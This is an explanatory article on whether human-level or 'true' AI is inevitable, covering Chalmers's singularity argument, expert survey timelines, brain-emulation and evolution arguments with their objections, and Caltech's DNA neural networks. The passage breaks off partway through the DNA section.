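# Is True Artificial Intelligence Inevitable? The Arguments, the Evidence and What Experts Expect

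## What it means to say that true AI is inevitable

True artificial intelligence, or true AI, is a popular name for a machine with intelligence as general as a person's. A chess program can only play chess, but a machine with general intelligence could do many unrelated kinds of work, each about as well as a capable person. Some researchers, company leaders and writers think engineers are bound to build such a machine, probably within decades. A related claim is that nobody can rule out the arrival of superintelligence within the lifetimes of people now alive. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work.

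The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He called this a conjecture and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. In 1955 the organisers of a summer project at Dartmouth College conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than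 people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Academic philosophers paid little attention until David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity*. Systematic surveys soon followed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 respondents surveyed in 2012 and 2013. A larger series of surveys began in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes its 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

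### Four claims in one word

People who call true AI "inevitable" do not all mean the same thing. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, put to 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 the statement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is inevitable". AGI usually means AI that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, but the survey team offered no definition, and their statement carried neither a date nor a condition. Some 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% answered "neither". Those who agreed could have had any of these claims in mind:

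- True AI is possible. No law of nature stands in its way.
- People will build true AI if research continues without major disruption. This is conditional inevitability.
- Someone will build true AI whatever people decide. This is unconditional inevitability.
- Nobody can rule out superintelligence within the lifetimes of people now alive.

Showing that a machine is possible does not show that it is conditionally inevitable. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, but never completed it. Turing credited him with all the essential ideas and argued that any digital computer can do the work of any other, given enough storage and speed. The engine was therefore possible in principle. But it would have been about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of 1950, and it was not a very attractive prospect in its own day. Scientific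 work continued for a century, but nobody found the engine worth finishing.

Conditional inevitability does not imply unconditional inevitability either. The first premise of Chalmers's argument is that there will be AI of at least human level "before long, absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that the outcome would be bad and stop the research. Someone can accept the premise and still conclude that true AI will never exist, because they expect a worldwide ban to hold.

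In the published argument, Chalmers counts as defeaters only the things that prevent people from exercising a capacity they have. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took "absent defeaters" more broadly to mean absent anything that may get in the way. That reading would leave the premise close to empty, since it would amount to the claim that AI will arrive unless something stops it. Under Chalmers's definition, the premise would be false if well-funded engineers worked in peace for centuries and failed because the task was beyond them. He concedes that the line blurs in places, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as proof that the capacity was never there. Even so, conditional inevitability is a claim that could turn out wrong. How likely the defeaters are is a separate question, and in his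 view considerations internal to AI cannot settle it.

Superintelligence could be inevitable in either sense and still not arrive within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, so a machine built in 2300 would be consistent with his premise. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Superintelligence may also be possible within our lifetimes without being inevitable in either sense. Someone who gives it a 5% chance by 2100 thinks it probably will not happen by then, but cannot rule it out.

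### What would count as true AI

Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers had refused to define his terms during a talk, but the article does define them. For Chalmers, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions assume that a single measure can rank any two systems by intelligence. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that others might question it.

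Survey designers have mostly avoided the problem by defining their milestones through work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term, although two leading surveys define it differently. Full automation of labour is a separate milestone in the later survey. For AGI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a definition close to the one in the founding charter of the company OpenAI. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

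The differences show up in hard cases, such as a hypothetical system that can prove theorems good enough for a mathematics journal but cannot run a shop or fold laundry.

| Milestone | Whose definition | What it takes | Does the theorem prover qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains | Only if it can also do most other valuable work |
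| HLMI | Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Only if it can also do most other professions |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, by unaided machines, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, by machines, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, as quoted by Müller and Bostrom | Performance far above that of humans in virtually all domains of interest | No, however good the theorems |

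If a definition contains the word "most", whether the system meets it depends on what else the system can do and on how one counts. Müller and Bostrom later wrote that they perhaps should have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Shops employ many people, so the system's failure there matters more if one counts workers than if one counts professions.

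HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, has not arrived if machines fall short of human workers on even one task, in either skill or cost. A robot that folded laundry perfectly at twice the cost of a human worker would not count. The definition exempts only tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. But neither of their milestones requires one machine that does everything. The theorem prover, the laundry robot and the shop manager could be separate machines, each covering its own part of the economy. Full automation of labour could therefore arrive without any single machine that matched the popular picture of true AI.

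Doing laundry and running a shop also test different things. Turing valued his game partly because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator cannot see or touch the players or demand practical demonstrations, so a machine that could never fold a shirt might still win. If general intelligence means intellectual ability in this sense, doing laundry is irrelevant to it. Running a shop is still partly relevant, because ordering stock, setting prices and settling a customer's complaint are intellectual tasks, even if stacking shelves is a physical one.

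The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected these abilities in roughly the opposite order from the hard case. They gave laundry folding at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years and expected publishable theorems to take longer. A machine that mastered mathematics first would therefore be ahead of their forecast for theorems but no closer to meeting their other forecasts.

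Different definitions explain part of the disagreement about dates, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that they do not explain all of it. People with similar training, working in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and careful forecasters give it as probabilities by year. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

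Read as one person's forecast, those figures give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The probability rises on average by a little over two percentage points a year from 2022 to 2040, then by slightly more than one point a year until 2075. The remaining 10% covers the possibilities that HLMI arrives after 2075 or never arrives.

The middle figure, 2040, is the median forecast, the year by which the forecaster thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived. This doesn't mean that HLMI will arrive in or around 2040, and another single year may be more likely. The median also doesn't show how long the wait might be if 2040 passes without HLMI. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 even if one is 90% confident that HLMI will arrive by 2045 and the other never reaches 90% for any year.

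A forecast of this kind also changes as time passes, even without other new information. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, which is little evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. The forecaster should then remove those 10 points and rescale the rest, so the chance of HLMI by 2040 becomes (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%. If the probability rises evenly between the stated years, the median moves from 2040 to about 2044.

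A group's forecast needs more careful reading, because each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers at that probability level. Any one respondent may not have given the combination 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean can also differ widely from the median. At the 50% level, the mean year in Müller and Bostrom was 2081, about four decades after the median, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers raise the mean.

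Respondents could also tick "never". Two people did so for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven for a 50% chance and 28, or 16.5%, for a 90% chance. So at least 21 people ticked "never" for a 90% chance but not for a 50% chance. They could think HLMI more likely than not and still see more than a 10% chance that it would never arrive, even if science continued undisturbed. These respondents rejected conditional inevitability, but the published averages do not reflect this because Müller and Bostrom excluded the "never" answers.

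Grace and colleagues combined their answers in another way. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, and then averaged the curves. This gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. A gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, so the averaged curve cannot include the possibility that HLMI never arrives. Its rise towards 100% comes from the method and is not evidence that HLMI is inevitable.

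The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that the first group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. A single year such as 2047 does not show that difference. That estimate also dates from October 2023, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a newer round of the same survey, from 2024.

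### What "if science continues" leaves out

Both surveys told respondents to assume, when they dated HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers therefore leave out the risk of wars, economic collapse and other disasters, which an estimate of the overall chance must include. Suppose the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50% if science continues without major disruption, the chance of such a disruption before then is 20%, and a disrupted world would not build HLMI by that date. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The 20% is only an illustration, as the survey answers contain no estimate of it.

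The 2023 survey attached the condition to HLMI but not to full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason the two sets of answers differ by about seventy years.

It is less clear whether the condition also excludes a decision to stop developing AI. Some respondents might regard a treaty against advanced AI as a major negative disruption and ignore the possibility, while others might regard it as ordinary politics, or as a good thing, and lower their probability. Grace and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by telling respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. They were more explicit about narrower tasks, defining a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it within a year if it chose to, and telling respondents to ignore whether it would. Because such forecasts concern what people will be able to build and not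 what they will choose to build, even a forecast of 100% would not settle whether true AI is unconditionally inevitable.

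## Arguments from theory that machines can match human intelligence

Almost everyone who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving one day. The reasons for thinking it possible come from theory, and Chalmers gave two of them to support his premise that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. One argument starts from the brain and the other from evolution, and neither relies on how well any existing AI system performs.

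The arguments also leave open how engineers would build such a machine. Chalmers lists four possible methods: emulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving a population of programs, training a system with a learning algorithm, and writing the whole program by hand. He considers only the last unlikely to work.

### The emulation argument

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as the brain does. Chalmers argues from it as follows:

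1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a chess player would have to play the way she does, but it would not have to choose her exact move in every position.

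Given Chalmers's definition of a defeater, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. Each premise has critics.

### Is the brain a machine?

Cartesian dualists hold that the mind is non-physical and acts on the brain. If they are right, and nobody can reproduce the non-physical part, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness and does not consider the matter entirely settled, but he finds little evidence that a non-physical process steers behaviour. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think an emulation could not reproduce its role.

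The philosopher J. R. Lucas attacked the same premise in 1961 with a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, provided that a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If S proved G, it would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

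Lucas reasoned that a theorem-proving machine is a formal system. A mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the machine's own Gödel sentence, G, is true, although the machine cannot prove it. Lucas concluded that the mathematician cannot be that machine, or any other machine that anyone proposes.

Critics usually reply that the mathematician has established less than Lucas supposed. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can normally prove that conditional statement too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. A formal system that captured everything one human brain does would be so long that nobody could check it for contradictions. People also contradict themselves, so the system might not be consistent.

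Chalmers also replies, without relying on the logic, that Lucas's argument would at most show that people are not ordinary computers. The emulation argument requires only that the brain follows physical laws and that people can somehow copy it, and the copy need not be an ordinary computer either.

### Can people emulate it?

The physicist Roger Penrose also holds that no computer program can reproduce human thought. Unlike a dualist, he accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, but he thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes, so human-level AI would still be possible. But if Penrose is right, faster computers of the present kind will not be enough to achieve it, and forecasts that extrapolate from them are much less convincing.

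Hubert Dreyfus came to a similar conclusion from everyday skill. In *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972, he argued that experts do not work by consulting rules. A good driver senses that a bend is too sharp for her speed, and usually cannot write down the rule she has applied, because there may not be one. The AI programs of the time consisted largely of explicit rules, so this was a serious objection to them. But it does not show that the brain is beyond emulation. As Chalmers points out, a brain can be a mechanical system without following symbolic rules, for example by working like an artificial neural network, which adjusts the strengths of many simple connections. (Dreyfus also thought that intelligence depends on having a body, which is a separate claim.)

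In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because the human brain and nervous system form a complex system that nobody can model perfectly. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, argues that they have shown only that a perfect model is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. It adds that they have not ruled out new kinds of theory, and that a useful model may not have to be perfect.

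The last point matters most here, because Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, yet a good simulation of the atmosphere produces storms and dry spells much like real ones. The comparison is limited, because a small error in a simulated brain might turn sensible speech into nonsense, whereas a simulated storm can be in the wrong place and still be realistic. Living brains do tolerate a good deal of disturbance, since people go on thinking after a bad night's sleep or a glass of wine. Only experiments can settle how much error an emulation could tolerate.

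In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, objects to forecasts that compare the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in a brain. He points out that a single neuron handles information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor does. Different parts of the nervous system also perform very different kinds of computation.

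The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends heavily on how much detail the simulation must include. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that an extremely simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second. A model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes about 1.2 million, and one that also divides the cell into many separate compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that. A human brain has a little under 100 billion neurons, so simulating all of them in real time would take roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second with the simplest model, 10¹⁷ with the electrical one, and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ with the most detailed. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 performed somewhat more than 10¹⁸, which is enough for the first two models but hundreds of times too slow for the third. Nobody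 yet knows which level of detail a human emulation would need.

### How far emulation has got

Emulating a brain requires more than computing power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording neural activity, mapping the brain's structure, and building simulations. An emulation needs all three. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, but it does not directly show how strongly one neuron drives another or how a connection changes with experience. Much of that information has to come from recordings of living animals.

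The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Almost forty years later, nobody had produced a simulation that did everything the worm does. In 2024, a Chinese team published one of the more complete attempts, which modelled 136 of the neurons together with a simulated body. The virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive target much as real worms do, but that is only one of many behaviours. The team also had to tune the model's connections to match recorded activity, because the map did not include their strengths.

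Mapping has moved faster than simulation. Biologists finished mapping the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023, and of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, in 2024. That year, Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, led a team that turned the adult map into a working simulation. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also correctly predicted which neurons are involved when real flies start feeding, and it gave useful results for grooming.

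Shiu and his colleagues got this result with a simple model that treated all the neurons as the same basic kind of switch and left out the slower chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry. So the wiring alone accounts for a surprising amount of the fly's behaviour, at least in reflexes that run from a sense organ to a muscle. The result is much weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on memory, mood or learning, which matters most in an emulated person.

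Researchers have so far mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 a large American project published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about half a billion connections, along with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers can already run networks with as many model neurons as a mammal's brain, but without a map of the real connections they have to fill in the wiring from averages and guesses, so these networks do not emulate any particular animal.

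None of this refutes Chalmers's premise. The work on flies supports the idea that a close enough simulation of a nervous system behaves as the nervous system does. But the work on worms is a reason for caution about the timing, "before long", because a complete map of a tiny nervous system did not lead to a complete emulation within a generation.

### Would an emulation be intelligent?

John Searle argued in 1980 that even an emulated brain that talks and solves problems as the original did might not understand anything. He imagined a man who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the book's rules for the symbols and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He runs the program correctly but understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never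 enough for understanding.

Ned Block made a related point a year later by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could hold a conversation by looking up each reply, but few people would call it intelligent.

Critics of Searle often reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. Chalmers sides with them. He believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the important internal features of a mind. That would apply to an emulation but not to Block's machine, which only looks things up.

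But the emulation argument doesn't depend on whether Searle is right. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, and Searle's thought experiment assumes that the man in the room gives excellent answers. The survey milestones also depend on what work machines can do, not on whether they understand it. Searle's objection is very important to the question of whether such machines would have minds, but it gives little reason to doubt that people can build them.

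### The evolution argument

Chalmers's other argument does not require anyone to copy a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying small variations and keeping the ones that survived. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to match it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

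One can resist the argument by holding that evolution had divine help or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore suggests a stricter version, in which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". People who hold this objection must then reject the first premise, and anyone who accepts that premise has fewer grounds to reject the second. Chalmers thinks the first premise is still plausible.

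Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence but question how easy it was. In one possibility they consider, simple designs for intelligence are common, and most planets with life eventually produce a species as clever as people. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets does so. The existence of people does not favour the first possibility, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered by the need for somebody to exist to collect it.

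Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

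- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of it if the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her own existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Before she learns her room number, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Her room number then cancels this out, and heads and tails are equally likely.

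Under the first rule alone, human existence does not help to decide whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption makes the easy case 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one for someone who began undecided, because the easy case contains that many times as many observers. The evolution argument would then hold almost regardless of what biologists found. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The same assumption leads to other conclusions that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain of it.

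Without the Self-Indication Assumption, the useful evidence comes from traits that evolved outside the human line, since no selection effect guarantees that people will find those. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food without any training. The evolution of simple worms into animals that learn and use tools therefore did not depend on a single improbable event.

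Luck could still have played a part elsewhere. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so octopuses and people could both owe their intelligence to the same improbable event. A crow's brain may also work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. And no species outside the human family has reached that level, though people may have taken the niche that such a species would have filled. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the Self-Indication Assumption, the evidence is still consistent with human-level intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve. But the animal evidence rules out many of the ways in which evolving it could have been hard, so human-level AI should still seem somewhat more feasible.

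Even if intelligence evolves easily, engineers might not have enough computing power to reproduce its evolution. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, a deliberately high figure, and raise it to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all those neurons a billion times faster than real time. With the simplest neuron model, that would take 10³⁷ operations per second, and they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ for different levels of detail. The fastest computer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would bring them to around 10³¹, the bottom of the range.

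Engineers could certainly do better than a blind rerun of evolution. Much of evolution's effort went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept repeating mutations that had always been lethal, and a computer needs no cells to supply its energy. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether such savings would reduce the computation required by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. They also observe that evolution does not justify confidence in engineers' skill, and that someone who had enough of that confidence for other reasons would not need the evolution argument.

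The selection effect makes evolution a weaker guide to how difficult it is to produce human-level intelligence. Evolution still shows that a physical process can produce it, because one success is enough to prove that, however lucky it was.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

The leading AI companies rely mainly on machine learning rather than emulation or simulated evolution. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in practice. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle. They reject the belief that it is feasible and that it will inevitably arrive soon.

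In computer science, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it becomes impractically long as the problem gets larger. A method that takes n² steps for a problem of size n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish in a useful time.

The proof begins with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If even she cannot succeed, the reasoning goes, real engineers have no chance. The main steps are these:

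1. Define the task. Dr. Ingenia receives examples of situations and human behaviours, drawn from a distribution D. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length K, that behaves suitably in further situations.
2. Set a low standard. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of suitable ones in situation s, a random choice succeeds with probability |Bₛ| / |B|. With 1,000 possible behaviours, of which ten are suitable, that is 1%. The program only has to beat this figure by a small margin, and the learning method only has to find such a program in a small share of attempts.
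3. Take a problem already known to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of strings of ones and zeros, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
4. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method, and give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". If a perfect program exists, her method will sometimes return one that clearly beats a coin. If none exists, it never can. Testing the results on fresh examples shows which case is true.
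5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error lies in how the proof uses D. At the start, D describes how people behave, but by the fourth step it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. It then could not solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

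Human behaviour has structure that a learning method can use. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong when a proof ignores such structure by replacing human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, yet a neural network did it successfully in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

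The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. Researchers call a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias. Guerzhoy argues that any proof about human-level AI would have to show either that no inductive bias suits human behaviour or that nobody can find one that does. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of an earlier talk by van Rooij attaches a similar condition to the theorem, describing learning a model of human cognition as intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

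One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could go into the training data and make the learning easier. The proof could instead rely on examples that nobody could learn from, such as messages encrypted with a secret key that is missing from the data, but it would then have little bearing on ordinary human behaviour.

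Van Rooij and Guest still tell researchers that AI systems "cannot scale" to human cognition. But their proof has difficulties, and so do other arguments for limits on AI. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reviews a range of arguments that language models face fundamental limits, and finds that even those that can be stated mathematically are far from proven. Often the cognitive science needed to prove them does not exist yet. In other cases the mathematics concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and engineers may only ever face easier ones.

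Children are another reason to doubt that the task is intractable. They learn to behave like people within a few years and from limited experience, so at least one learning system with suitable biases exists. But evolution may have needed an enormous search to find those biases, and the example of children does not show that engineers can find them or build them into a computer. Guerzhoy does not claim that they can, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

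### Why theory gives no date

The arguments that machines can match human intelligence are much stronger than the arguments that they will do so soon. The claim that computers can closely simulate lawful physical processes is about what is possible in principle, and it would have been just as true in 1800, before computers existed. Predicting a date requires knowing how much detail an emulation needs, how soon biologists can measure it, or how quickly engineers will find a shortcut. The arguments from the nature of the brain and the history of evolution don't answer those questions.

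Some forecasters have used trends in computer hardware to estimate when machines will match human intelligence. Chalmers thought in 2010 that these trends were a poor guide, because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close to doing so. Loeb adds that scientific progress can make a goal look further away. As people moved from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers were discovering that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so the part left to explore grew faster than the ability to reach it. Similarly, each discovery about neurons may add to what an artificial brain has to reproduce. Loeb allows that the process may end in something like human intelligence but thinks nobody can foresee how long it will take.

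His argument is strongest against attempts to copy the brain. It is weaker against machines that reach similar results by other means, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Today's language models use units far simpler than living neurons, so a new discovery about neurons does not by itself make human-level performance harder or easier for them to reach. The evidence on whether they can reach it has to come from what they can do.

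The conclusion is also conditional. Prinz (2013) described even superintelligence as likely but "not quite inevitable" on Chalmers's premises, because defeaters could still prevent it. Two people could accept that the brain is a machine, that a good enough copy would be intelligent and that people will one day be able to make one. One could still give human-level AI a 90% chance by 2050 and the other a 10% chance, without either contradicting the theory.

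## Neural networks in test tubes and robots with artificial muscles

The emulation argument assumes that a machine can do what a brain does even if it is made of different materials. A few laboratories have tested this on a very small scale, and journalists have sometimes reported the results as progress towards true AI. In 2011, Softpedia's *Artificial Neural Network Created at Caltech* said that scientists had "grown" a neural network in a test tube for the first time, and that this brought true AI a step closer.

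Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) mixed the test-tube network from synthetic DNA, without any cells, to test whether chemicals can carry out a calculation that computer scientists borrowed, in simplified form, from the brain. Other groups grow networks of living neurons in a dish and connect them to a computer to test whether brain cells can still learn outside a brain.

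### How DNA can add and compare

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, A, T, C and G. A binds to T and C binds to G, so two strands with complementary sequences stick together as a double helix. The Caltech team used a process called strand displacement. It starts with a double helix in which one strand is longer than its partner, leaving a short single-stranded tail called a toehold. A free strand that is complementary to the longer strand can attach to the toehold and then push the partner off, base by base. The free strand is the input, and the displaced partner is the output, which can serve as the input of another step.

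A series of such steps can imitate a linear threshold function, which is a simple model of a neuron. The model neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ, that is, if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ. In the test tube it works roughly like this:

1. Each input has its own type of strand. If the strand is present, the input is 1, and if it is absent, the input is 0.
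2. The input strand releases product strands from a stock of "weight" molecules. A fuel strand frees the input to react again, so it eventually uses up the whole stock. The size of the stock is therefore the weight.
3. Further reactions convert the products of all the inputs into one common strand, whose concentration is the weighted sum.
4. Threshold molecules absorb the common strand. They have longer toeholds than the molecules in the next step, so they react first.
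5. Any common strand left over releases the output strand, again and again, until the signal reaches full strength.

Suppose two inputs have weights of 6 and 5 units and the threshold is 8. One input alone produces at most 6 units, and the threshold molecules absorb them all. Both inputs together produce 11 units, so 3 are left over and the neuron fires. Some weights in the model are negative, but a concentration cannot be, so the team represented each signal with two types of strand, one for 1 and one for 0.

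### A guessing game with four neurons

Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built four of these neurons and connected each one to the others, so that the network could complete a partial pattern. According to Caltech, the whole network took 112 different DNA strands. (Softpedia mistakenly gave this as the number for each neuron.)

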